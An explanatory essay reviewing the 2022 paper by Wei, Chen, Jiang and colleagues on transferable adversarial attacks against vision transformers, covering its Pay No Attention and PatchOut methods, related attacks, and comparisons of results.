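# Yu-Gang Jiang and colleagues on transferable adversarial attacks against vision transformers

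## Adversarial images, vision transformers and the 2022 paper

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet an image classifier (a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) gets it wrong. Some also fool networks other than the one used to make them. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way of making such examples using vision transformers, a type of classifier that Google researchers had introduced the year before. Yu-Gang Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai is the last of the paper's six authors.

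Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that random noise harms a classifier far less than adversarial perturbations do, even when the noise is much stronger. They also printed adversarial examples on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and fed the photographs to a classifier, which still got a large fraction of them wrong.

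### The attacker's problem

An attacker normally needs a network's weights and gradients to compute a harmful change to an image. The weights are the numbers set by training, and the gradients measure how the output would shift if each input value changed slightly. An attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker has neither, but can craft adversarial examples on a surrogate model, a network that is open to inspection, and then try them on the unseen network, the victim model. Transferability is how often an example made on the surrogate also fools the victim. Researchers report an attack success rate, the percentage of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies. They usually start from images that the models classify correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

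The change also has to stay small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size in the 2022 paper, consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The attacker may alter every number, but usually none by more than 16, so a value of 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116. Kurakin and colleagues used this limit because people see such changes as faint noise, if they see them at all.

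As a formula, the attacker's goal is

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 16.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation (the change to the image) and $f$ the surrogate. $J$ is the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct label, so it rises as that probability falls. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attack does not aim for a particular wrong label.

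This formula doesn't include the victim, which is the model the attacker wants to fool. The attacker raises a different model's loss and hopes that the victim's loss rises too.

The standard way to raise the loss is the basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues. Each step computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, throws away its size, keeps its sign, and moves the value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction:

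$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{\,x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x_t),y))\,\}.$$

The 2022 paper uses ten steps with a step size of $\alpha = 1.6$. If the gradient for a pixel value is positive at all ten steps, the value rises by 16. If the gradient is positive at seven steps and negative at three, the value rises by only 6.4, because the opposing steps cancel. The clipping function keeps the value within the permitted range. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use the same limit, step size and number of steps in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, and describe these settings as common practice.

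BIM almost always fools its surrogate but fools other models much less often. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran it on Inception v3, a convolutional neural network (CNN), the older kind of image classifier. Its images fooled Inception v3 every time but fooled the closely related Inception v4 only 22.8 per cent of the time. A cruder attack, which makes the full change of 16 in one step, fooled Inception v3 less often (72.3 per cent) and Inception v4 more often (28.2 per cent). Adding steps to BIM gradually lowered its success on unseen models.

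Dong and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that has learned its training data too closely. Two networks trained for the same task have similar but not identical boundaries between categories, and each has odd regions where it alone misclassifies images. A greedy search on one network easily ends in such a region.

Their remedy was momentum (MI). Instead of following the latest gradient, each step follows a running total:

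$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x J(f(x_t),y)\|_1}.$$

The division scales every gradient to the same overall size. With $\mu = 1$, the setting that transferred best, $g$ is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far, and a single outlying gradient can no longer dominate the direction of the step. Success on Inception v4 rose from 22.8 to 48.8 per cent, while success on the surrogate stayed at 100 per cent. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions than under BIM, and they think this carries the image past the odd pockets. They also suggest that steadier steps cancel less, which makes the total perturbation larger, and that the larger size alone may help. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

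Momentum has limited effect when the surrogate and victim are different types of model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adversarial examples made with momentum on ResNet-50, a CNN, fooled VGG-16, another CNN, 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for a vision transformer.

### How a vision transformer reads an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer, a design for processing text, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. A learned linear map converts the 768 numbers in each patch (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours) into a vector, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The sequence also includes the class token, a vector that doesn't represent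 any part of the image. This token takes in information from the patches as it passes through the layers, and the network uses its final state to classify the image.

The patches exchange information through self-attention, the mechanism at the centre of the original transformer of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each patch's vector, a layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) explains their roles by comparison with a database. An ordinary database returns the value stored under the one key that equals the query. Attention returns a blend of all the values, in proportions that depend on how well each key fits the query:

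$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \text{output} = A\,v.$$

The entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the attention weight that sets how much patch $i$ draws on patch $j$. The softmax function makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to 1. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{D_h}$, where $D_h$ is the length of a query, keeps them moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small.

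The base version of the ViT computes 12 such tables of weights in parallel in each of its 12 layers, or 144 tables for one image. Each table is 197 by 197, including the class token. Training fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the model computes new attention weights for every image. A change to one patch therefore affects the output through both the value that the patch contributes and the proportions in which the patches draw on one another.

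A CNN slides small learned filters across the picture and applies the same filter at every position, so each layer combines only neighbouring pixels, and a shifted object produces a shifted response. It combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. A ViT can do this from the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads (the parallel units within a layer) drew on most of the image even in the lowest layers, though others stayed local. Apart from the initial cutting into patches, a ViT has almost nothing built in about the two-dimensional structure of images, so it has to learn spatial relations from data. When trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, ViTs scored a few percentage points below comparable CNNs. With 14 million to 300 million training images, they matched or outperformed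 the CNNs.

### Weak transfer from transformers

By 2021 several groups had reported that adversarial examples made on ViTs transferred poorly, and that large ViTs were no better as surrogates than small ones. This was odd because the larger models classified ordinary images more accurately and had presumably learned richer features. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) attributed these results to the attack rather than to weak features.

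A standard attack computes its loss from the final state of the class token, but the token also has a state after every earlier block (a block is one attention layer with the small network that follows it). Naseer and colleagues passed each of these states through the model's own final classifier, which turned one 12-block ViT into 12 classifiers of increasing depth, and attacked all of them together. They named this procedure self-ensemble. An image that fools many classifiers at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one.

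The final classifier had been trained only on the last state, and its accuracy on the states from the first six blocks was close to zero. So Naseer and colleagues added a small trainable module after each block, froze the rest of the network and trained the modules for one pass through ImageNet. They call this token refinement.

The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that changed the answer of the victim, the CNN ResNet-152. Momentum attacks on three sizes of DeiT, a family of ViTs, produced the images.

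| Surrogate | Momentum alone | With self-ensemble | With token refinement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (5 million parameters) | 45.56 | 45.58 | 54.02 |
| DeiT-S (22 million) | 45.06 | 49.52 | 61.72 |
| DeiT-B (86 million) | 44.66 | 54.30 | 70.18 |

The largest surrogate was marginally the worst under the standard attack but the best under the full method, about 8 points ahead of the middle-sized one and 16 ahead of the smallest. This is good evidence that the larger models held transferable information that the standard attack did not use, but weaker evidence for the abstract's claim that poor transfer was "only due to" the attack procedure. For DeiT-B, self-ensemble on the unmodified network gained about 10 points. The remaining 16 came after new layers were added and further training was done on ImageNet, so some of that gain may come from the new layers.

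Wei and colleagues raised two practical objections to self-ensemble and token refinement. First, many later ViT designs have too few class tokens for an ensemble. CaiT inserts the token only in its later layers, and PiT and Visformer offer few usable states or none. Second, token refinement needs the ImageNet training set and extra computing time. The second objection is fair, although the training took less than a day on a single graphics processor. The first is somewhat overstated. Naseer and colleagues note that the average of the patch vectors can replace a missing class token, and they made this work on MLP-Mixer, which has neither a class token nor attention. There, self-ensemble raised the momentum attack's success rate against ResNet-152 from 32.66 to 49.82 per cent, before any refinement. Still, the method has to be adapted to each new design, which would not be necessary for an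 attack on something that all ViTs share.

### The paper and its claim

Zhipeng Wei, Jingjing Chen, Zuxuan Wu and Yu-Gang Jiang of Fudan University set out to build such an attack with Micah Goldblum and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland. Wei and Chen contributed equally, and Wu and Jiang are the corresponding authors. Jiang, of Fudan's School of Computer Science, had already published with Wei and Chen on black-box attacks against video-recognition models. The six posted the paper as a preprint in September 2021, and it was published in June 2022 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, one of the main general conferences on artificial intelligence (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

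The paper opens with the claim that standard attacks perform poorly on ViTs when they ignore the models' architecture, and so give a false picture of how vulnerable these models are. The paper's own measurements illustrate the poor performance. BIM examples made on the base ViT fooled other ViTs about 27 per cent of the time and ordinary CNNs about 11 per cent.

An attack success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because a better attack may cause many more failures. A low rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. In a transfer attack, the victim may be hard to fool, or the surrogate may yield examples that fool few models besides itself. Wei and colleagues made all their adversarial examples on ViTs and tested them on both ViTs and CNNs, so their results bear on the vulnerability of transformers only where the victim is also a transformer. With CNN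 victims, a higher rate shows that a ViT has become a better surrogate.

Jiang and colleagues proposed changing how the attacker computes the perturbation without changing the surrogate model. The attack leaves out the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights and updates only a random subset of patches at each step. It needs no class token or extra training.

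## How the attack works: ignoring attention gradients and attacking random patches

Wei and colleagues add three components to BIM. Pay No Attention (PNA) omits attention gradients, PatchOut attacks randomly chosen patches, and an extra loss term rewards larger perturbations. They call the combination the dual attack, after PNA and PatchOut, but in their tests the extra term improved the attack more than PatchOut did when each was used alone.

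### Pay No Attention

Because a change to the image alters both the attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the values $v_j$, the product rule gives the gradient of a head's output for patch $i$ two terms:

$$\partial\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}v_j\Big)=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\partial v_j+\sum_j v_j\,\partial A_{ij}.$$

The first term is the effect of changing what each patch contributes while the attention weights stay fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights. PNA sets the second term to zero in every head by treating $A$ as a constant when computing gradients. The weights remain in the first term, so a patch that many others attend to strongly still receives a large gradient.

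A small example shows how this affects a signed step. An image has two patches, each described by a single number, 2 for patch one and 0 for patch two. Each patch's query, key and value all equal its number. Patch one's attention score is 2 × 2 = 4 for itself and 2 × 0 = 0 for patch two. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the output for patch one is 1.964. The attacker wants to raise that output.

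| Part of the gradient | Patch one | Patch two |
|---|---|---|
| Through the values (all that PNA keeps) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Through the attention weights | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Full gradient | 1.12 | −0.05 |

Both methods raise patch one, but the full gradient lowers patch two and PNA raises it. The full gradient is right for this head. Lowering patch two to −0.1 lifts the output to 1.969, because patch one then gives it less attention, while raising it to 0.1 cuts the output to 1.958. PNA therefore gives up some accuracy on the surrogate for a direction that may suit other models better. For example, if a victim's queries and keys are half as large, its attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and its full gradient for patch two is +0.07. The surrogate's PNA step on patch two then raises the victim's output, while the ordinary step lowers it. The ordinary step would work better on a victim more like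 the surrogate, so experiments are needed to show whether PNA helps on real networks.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring attention gradients on ViT-B/16, the base ViT, with 2,000 images. They divided its 12 attention layers into three groups of four and tried all eight ways of keeping or cutting the attention gradients in each group. The attack's success rate on unseen models was lowest, at 29.92 per cent, when they kept the gradients in every group. It rose as they cut the gradients in more groups, reaching a high of 42.47 per cent when they cut all three.

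### PatchOut and the term for larger perturbations

PatchOut came from a similar preliminary test. Wei and colleagues made perturbations that each covered only ten random patches, then stacked them. The stack fooled unseen models more often than a perturbation optimised on the whole image at once. They took this as a sign that varied inputs reduce overfitting, as randomly resizing the image does in attacks on CNNs.

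In the full method, each step draws 130 of the 196 patches at random, and the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(f(x+M\odot\delta),\,y)+\lambda\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 on the chosen patches and 0 on the other 66, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the surrogate receives the original pixels in those 66 patches. After the last step, the attacker adds the whole perturbation to the image. The second part is the L2 term, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

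Without the L2 term, PatchOut leaves much of the permitted change unused. On average, a patch is among the 130 chosen in 6.6 of the ten steps, so its pixel values can move by about 10.6 instead of 16, even if the gradient never changes sign. Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, make the related criticism that random discarding can keep the perturbation from reaching its best state in only ten steps.

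The L2 term largely removes this problem, though the paper does not discuss this effect. The mask applies to the classification loss but not to the L2 term, so in a patch left out of the current step, the only gradient is that of the L2 term, $\lambda\delta/\|\delta\|_2$, which has the same sign as $\delta$. Because BIM uses only the sign, a perturbation of +1.6 grows by a full step to +3.2, however small $\lambda$ is. Perturbations outside the random subset therefore keep growing in the same direction, and only patches that PatchOut has never chosen stay at zero. If the loss gradients agree from step to step, this raises the average reach from about 10.6 to about 15.2.

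This assumes signed steps. The algorithm printed in the paper adds the gradient itself, with no sign function, but that is probably an omission. Wei and colleagues built their attack on BIM, and their step size of 1.6 is the limit of 16 divided by ten steps, which makes sense only if every step is full size.

In the chosen patches, the L2 term decides the direction only where the gradient of the loss is weak. There it pushes the perturbation's values away from zero and makes them less likely to move back. Wei and colleagues took the term from a 2021 paper by Chen, Tao and colleagues, *Going Far Boosts Attack Transferability, but Do Not Do It*. The dual attack keeps the change to every pixel value within the same limit of 16 as its competitors, but it probably uses more of that limit on average. Some of its advantage over attacks without the term may therefore come only from larger perturbations.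 Wei and colleagues do not report the average perturbation size, which would help to show whether this is the case.

They chose the two settings by testing which values worked best against black-box ViTs. Of seven patch counts from 10 to 196, tested without the L2 term, 130 did best. With few patches, the attack was too weak after ten steps, and with all 196 it is the same as BIM. Of five values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10, 0.1 did best. A very large $\lambda$ would lock most pixel values into the direction of their first step, which would defeat the purpose of taking ten steps.

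### What each component contributes

Wei and colleagues then tested the components separately and together, using ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. The figures are average attack success rates in per cent.

| Components | ViTs | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BIM) | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| L2 term | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
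| PatchOut and L2 term | 48.82 | 24.55 | 14.67 |
| L2 term and PNA | 49.69 | 22.36 | 13.54 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

PNA is the most effective single component. The L2 term comes second, ahead of PatchOut, although the paper discusses it least. Adding the L2 term improves results against ViTs by 13.9 points with PatchOut and 10.8 points without it, as one would expect if the term also makes up for the steps that PatchOut skips.

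The table has no row for PNA and PatchOut combined without the L2 term. The attack is named after these two methods, but readers cannot tell how well the pair works alone or how much the L2 term adds. The BIM baseline is also uncertain. It is 26.97 per cent here but 29.92 per cent in the earlier experiment, which also used BIM, ViT-B/16 and 2,000 images. The figure for PNA is 42.47 per cent in both, so its gain is either 15.5 or 12.6 points, depending on the baseline.

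Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, reran PNA and PatchOut and added the missing test of the two together. They added momentum to every attack and described PatchOut without an L2 term. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, momentum alone had an average success rate of 56.2 per cent across eight ViTs. PatchOut raised this to 61.3, PNA to 67.4, and the two together to 70.8. These averages include the surrogate, which the attacks fooled every time, so they overstate transfer and make the gains from PNA and PatchOut look smaller. Ming and colleagues exclude the surrogate and report averages of 49.9 per cent for momentum and 62.8 per cent for PNA in the same experiments.

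PNA also helped with the three other surrogates in that rerun. Excluding the surrogate itself, the success rate rose from 36.7 to 63.9 per cent for PiT-B, from 42.5 to 54.9 for Visformer-S and from 70.1 to 79.2 for CaiT-S/24. PatchOut was less reliable and brought no clear gain over momentum when CaiT-S/24 was the surrogate.

Momentum and the dual attack overlap more than these results suggest. In Wei and colleagues' tests, momentum alone nearly doubled BIM's success against ViTs, to 49.10 per cent. But adding momentum to the full dual attack raised success only from 59.15 to 59.70 per cent, though it helped more against CNNs. A likely reason is that the L2 term, like momentum, keeps pixel values moving in the direction they have already taken.

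### Are attention gradients specific to the surrogate?

Wei and colleagues say PNA works mainly because attention has "highly model-specific properties". A perturbation that relies on how one network redistributes its attention will fail on a network that redistributes it differently, whereas the features carried by the values are more widely shared across networks.

The results above fit this account, and so does an experiment on the forward pass. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) randomly dropped attention maps (the tables of attention weights) while computing the perturbation. With ViT-B/16, this raised the average success rate of a momentum attack from about 51 to 57 per cent, which suggests that some of the surrogate's attention makes attacks transfer less well.

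Weakening the gradient in parts of a ViT other than the attention weights also helps. The skip gradient method, an older attack for CNNs, shrinks the gradient that passes through a network's layers relative to the gradient that bypasses them along shortcut connections. It does not single out attention weights. In Wei and colleagues' own comparison, it raised BIM's success against ViTs from 26.2 to 52.3 per cent, averaged over four surrogates. In the 2023 rerun, PNA beat this method with three of the four surrogates but did worse with CaiT-S/24.

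Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tried their own technique on one part of the network at a time. For attention, it cuts the gradients to a quarter of their size and deletes only the rows and columns that contain the most extreme values. This gave a success rate of 67.4 per cent with ViT-B/16, the same as PNA, so deleting every attention gradient brought no extra benefit. Treating the rest of each block this way too raised success to 73.6 per cent. When Ming and colleagues adjusted one kind of module at a time, the success rates were similar: 70.4 per cent for attention, 68.8 for the queries, keys and values, and 67.8 for the small networks between attention layers.

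These experiments support a weaker claim than the paper's, which is that large gradients inside a ViT tend to hurt transfer and that the attention weights are the best single place to reduce them. Showing that attention gradients are unusually model-specific would require computing gradients for the same image on several models and checking whether the attention gradients agree less than the others, which Wei and colleagues did not do.

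Later researchers also disagree with PNA's choice of where to remove attention gradients. Ming and colleagues remove them only in the deep layers and scale them down in the shallow ones, because they think shallow attention is more generic. *TESSER* (2025), another attack on ViTs, follows the same principle. For Visformer-S, a shallow network, Ming and colleagues got the best results without completely removing the gradients in any layer. This does not contradict the experiment on the three groups of layers, which only tested keeping each group's gradients whole or removing them, not scaling them down.

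Ren and colleagues compared removing attention gradients with weakening them. They used ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and averaged the results over six other ViTs and six CNNs.

| Attack | Mean attention gradient | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | 21.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.9 |
| PNA | 0 | 60.6 |
| Attention map diversification | 5.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 80.3 |

Attention map diversification, part of Ren and colleagues' own method, leaves about a quarter of the original gradient and does far better than PNA. The smaller gradient doesn't explain the whole difference, because the method also changes the forward pass by multiplying each attention weight by a random number between −24 and 26 and applying the softmax again. The attack therefore uses a somewhat different surrogate at every step, which is itself a way to avoid overfitting. Ren and colleagues regard this variety as the main cause and the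 weaker gradient as a side effect.

The comparison is also unfavourable to PNA. Ren and colleagues applied every method to the same five of the 12 blocks, chosen because their own method worked best there. Two rival methods lost between 12 and 16 points when confined to those blocks. The table still shows that PNA gains nearly 10 points even when it cuts the gradients in fewer than half of the blocks, and that the best attack need not remove them completely.

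### Do the patches interact less?

The second reason that Wei and colleagues give concerns cooperation between different parts of a perturbation. Suppose that changing patch one alone raises the loss by 1, changing patch two alone also raises it by 1, and changing both raises it by 3. The extra 1 is their interaction. With more patches, the definition averages this extra effect over different sets $S$ of other patches that the attacker has also changed:

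$$I_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the harm done by the part of the perturbation in $S$. The measure comes from game theory, where it describes how much two players gain by working together.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) linked interactions to transfer in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They proved that attacks with many steps generally produce larger interactions than single-step attacks of similar size, and found on several CNNs that perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well. Intuitively, a slightly different network can easily disrupt a pattern whose parts work only in combination. They then built the interaction-reduced (IR) attack, which subtracts the average interaction from the attacker's objective. Between CNNs, it usually raised success by more than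 10 percentage points. For example, when attacks made on DenseNet-201 were tested on Inception v4, success rose from 37.6 to 63.0 per cent.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extended the theory and argued that twelve existing attacks, including momentum but not PNA, all reduce interaction. They argued that the link arises because networks often rank different wrong categories second.

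Wei and colleagues argue that skipping the attention gradients lets the attack treat each patch individually, which reduces interaction. This is plausible but does not follow from the method. In the two-patch example, the ordinary gradient for patch two is negative only because patch one has such a high value, and PNA removes that dependence. But interaction is a property of the finished perturbation in the complete network, where attention still mixes the patches. PNA changes how the attacker searches for a perturbation and does not limit the interactions in the result.

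The paper's comparison of attacks casts some doubt on this explanation. If less interaction were a major reason for PNA's success, an attack that penalises interaction directly should also do well on ViTs. The IR attack does this, but its average success rate across eight ViTs was 27.1 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for BIM.

That result is evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Wang, Ren and colleagues ran the IR attack for 100 steps, whereas Wei and colleagues set ten steps for iterative attacks, and the penalty may need more steps to work. The original version also measures interaction on a grid of 16 by 16 cells. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell is 14 pixels wide, so the cells don't line up with the 16-pixel patches of a ViT. The IR attack may therefore have failed to reduce interaction between patches.

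Wei and colleagues did not measure interactions for PNA or any other attack, although doing so takes fairly little compute. Wang, Ren and colleagues showed that the average interaction over all pairs of patches requires only the effect of each patch alone and the effect of the whole perturbation without that patch. For 196 patches, that is 394 runs of the network per image, including one with the full perturbation and one with none. Interaction values are sensitive to the size of the perturbation, so a fair test would need perturbations of equal size. It would therefore compare PNA with BIM and leave out the L2 term.

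## What the results say about transformers and convolutional networks

The claim that transformers are "more robust" than CNNs can mean that they withstand white-box attacks better, that adversarial examples made on CNNs rarely fool them, or that even examples made on other transformers rarely do. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, and none of them measures how useful it is as a surrogate for attacking other models. The 2021 studies tested different claims and used perturbations of very different sizes.

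### White-box attacks

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets, a widely used family of CNNs. They let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Among models trained only on ImageNet, ViTs kept more of their accuracy than ResNets of the same size, especially against an attack with several small steps. When the models were trained on about 13 million images, ResNets did better against a single-step attack and ViTs did better against the multi-step one.

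In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) concluded more broadly that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks. When pixel values could change by about a quarter of one level, a small ViT classified 55.4 per cent of images correctly, compared with 28.2 per cent for a ResNet-50. When they could change by about two and a half levels, none of the 20 models tested scored above 4 per cent.

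They trace the ViTs' advantage to the fine detail in perturbations. They used a filter to keep either the high-frequency part of a perturbation (rapid changes from pixel to pixel) or the low-frequency part (gradual changes over larger areas). At two and a half levels, the high-frequency part alone left ViT-B/16 with 33.4 per cent accuracy and the ResNet-50 with 3.3 per cent. The low-frequency part alone left them nearly equal, at 55.8 and 59.0 per cent.

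Not all transformers share this advantage. Under AutoAttack, a tougher set of four attacks, the small ViT scored 48.1 per cent at a quarter of a level. Swin-S, a transformer whose attention covers only a small window of the image at a time, scored 7.9 per cent, below the 14.3 per cent of ResNet-18, a small CNN.

Training may also explain part of the difference. Shao and colleagues used published models that their designers had tuned separately. *MIMIR* (2023), a paper on making ViTs more robust, cites later work in which CNNs with suitable training settings were as robust as ViTs. Wang and colleagues note that newer published ResNets, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust than older ones. *Patch-Fool* (2022) raises a different objection, similar to Wei and colleagues'. It argues that the belief that ViTs are robust rests on tests with attacks that weren't designed for them.

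At the perturbation limit used in the 2022 paper, neither ViTs nor CNNs are consistently more robust to white-box attacks. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) allowed changes of about 16 levels. Four of their six white-box attacks cut the accuracy of all seven ImageNet models, three ViTs and four CNNs, to 0.0 per cent. The other two attacks left some accuracy, with no consistent difference between the families. Under one of these, a single-step attack, the ViTs scored between 23 and 30 per cent and the CNNs between 12 and 61 per cent.

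### Early tests of transfer between the families

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested each family on adversarial examples made on the other. Examples made on ViTs lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, and examples made on ResNets lowered the ViTs' accuracy by at most 0.6. They concluded that adversarial patterns do not transfer between the two families. However, they again limited their perturbations to one level, a sixteenth of the usual limit in transfer attacks.

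With the usual limit, Mahmood and colleagues found that examples made on a large ViT fooled BiT-R50, a CNN pre-trained on more images than standard ImageNet contains, 34.3 per cent of the time. Examples made on BiT-R50 fooled the ViT 11.8 per cent of the time. The researchers proposed using the two kinds of model together as a defence against black-box attacks, since few examples would fool both.

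Transfer could be just as low within one family, though. The rates between BiT-R50 and a larger BiT model were 28.0 and 24.9 per cent, both lower than the rate from the ViT to BiT-R50. By this measure, two CNNs of the same design can have less in common than a CNN and a transformer.

Shao and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a single-step attack. ViTs were hard to fool with examples made on CNNs, but were good surrogates for attacking CNNs. They argue that fine, noise-like patterns tend to be specific to one model. Because ViTs respond less to these patterns, an attack on a ViT has to rely on coarser features that other models also use. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether removing the fine patterns from CNN-made examples improves transfer.

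### The dual attack's results

Wei and colleagues made adversarial examples on four transformers: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S. They tested the examples on these four and four other transformers, four ordinary CNNs and three adversarially trained CNNs, but did not count results on the model used to make each example. They used one image from each ImageNet category, choosing only images that every model classified correctly. The table gives average attack success rates as percentages.

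| Attack | ViTs | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 20.55 | 18.75 | 12.99 |
| BIM | 26.21 | 14.22 | 6.22 |
| Translation-invariant attack | 20.88 | 20.76 | 17.84 |
| Momentum | 49.10 | 35.63 | 21.53 |
| Skip gradient method | 52.28 | 31.73 | 15.64 |
| Dual attack | 58.67 | 42.61 | 22.38 |

The dual attack has the highest average in every column. Its lead over the best competitor is 6.4 percentage points on ViTs and 7.0 on ordinary CNNs, but only 0.85 on adversarially trained CNNs.

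In their introduction, Jiang and colleagues report gains of 15.86, 27.68 and 23.52 per cent. These are relative increases, each averaged over two comparisons, one with momentum and one with the skip gradient method. The 23.52 per cent gain, for adversarially trained CNNs, averages increases of about 4 per cent over momentum and 43 per cent over the skip gradient method. Momentum alone did almost as well as the dual attack on these models, while the skip gradient method did much worse.

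Combining the dual attack with momentum raised success on adversarially trained CNNs to 30.13 per cent, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The paper gives 21.53 per cent for momentum alone, supposedly with ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate, but this is exactly the average over all four surrogates. The text reports a relative gain of 28.54 per cent, which implies a starting point of about 23.4 per cent. The combination would then have added 6.7 points, rather than the 8.6 implied by the 21.53 figure.

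On average, the attacks fooled transformers more often than CNNs, but this may be because all the adversarial examples came from transformers and work best on the family that produced them. Wei and colleagues did not test this by attacking the same models with examples made on CNNs. Their results therefore can't establish that CNNs are more robust than transformers, which would contradict what most researchers believed in 2021. The results for the two families also overlapped. The dual attack fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 46.1 per cent of the time and the CNN Inception v3 47.95 per cent of the time.

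### Adversarially trained models

The three adversarially trained CNNs are Inception networks whose training included adversarial examples from several other networks. They are no longer a demanding test. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues attacked networks of this kind with examples made on an ordinary Inception v3 and succeeded 51 to 73 per cent of the time.

Ren and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 using ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, and report success rates of 43.9 per cent for momentum and 45.6 per cent for the dual attack with momentum. These rates are not directly comparable with Wei and colleagues' 22.38 per cent because the two studies chose their images differently. Ren and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from ImageNet's validation set, so the model probably misclassified some of them before any attack.

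The benchmark by Wang and colleagues suggests that most of the "successes" against its adversarially trained model are images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. When the examples were made on ResNet-50, BIM scored 39.7 per cent against that model and momentum scored 40.6, a difference of only 0.9 points. Against VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, the same two attacks scored 36.5 and 57.9 per cent. Even the weakest attack in the benchmark scored 38.4 per cent against the adversarially trained model.

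Ren and colleagues' benchmark does not report the model's error on unaltered images, but suppose it misclassifies 38 of every 100. PNA and PatchOut's score of 42.9 per cent would then mean about 5 real successes among the other 62 images, or 8 per cent. Even without this assumption, the 1.7-point difference between the dual attack and momentum is weak evidence that the method threatens adversarially trained models. A stronger attack can threaten them. The distribution relevant attack (DRA), which first retrains the surrogate, scored 70.8 per cent in the same benchmark.

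### Adding attacks made on CNNs

Wang and colleagues also provide the comparison missing from the 2022 paper by making adversarial examples on both a CNN and a ViT and testing them on the same eight models. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the attacks they tested. OPS combines gradients from many randomly altered versions of the image. PNA and PatchOut include momentum here.

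| Surrogate and attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, momentum | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-50, DRA | – | 96.8 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
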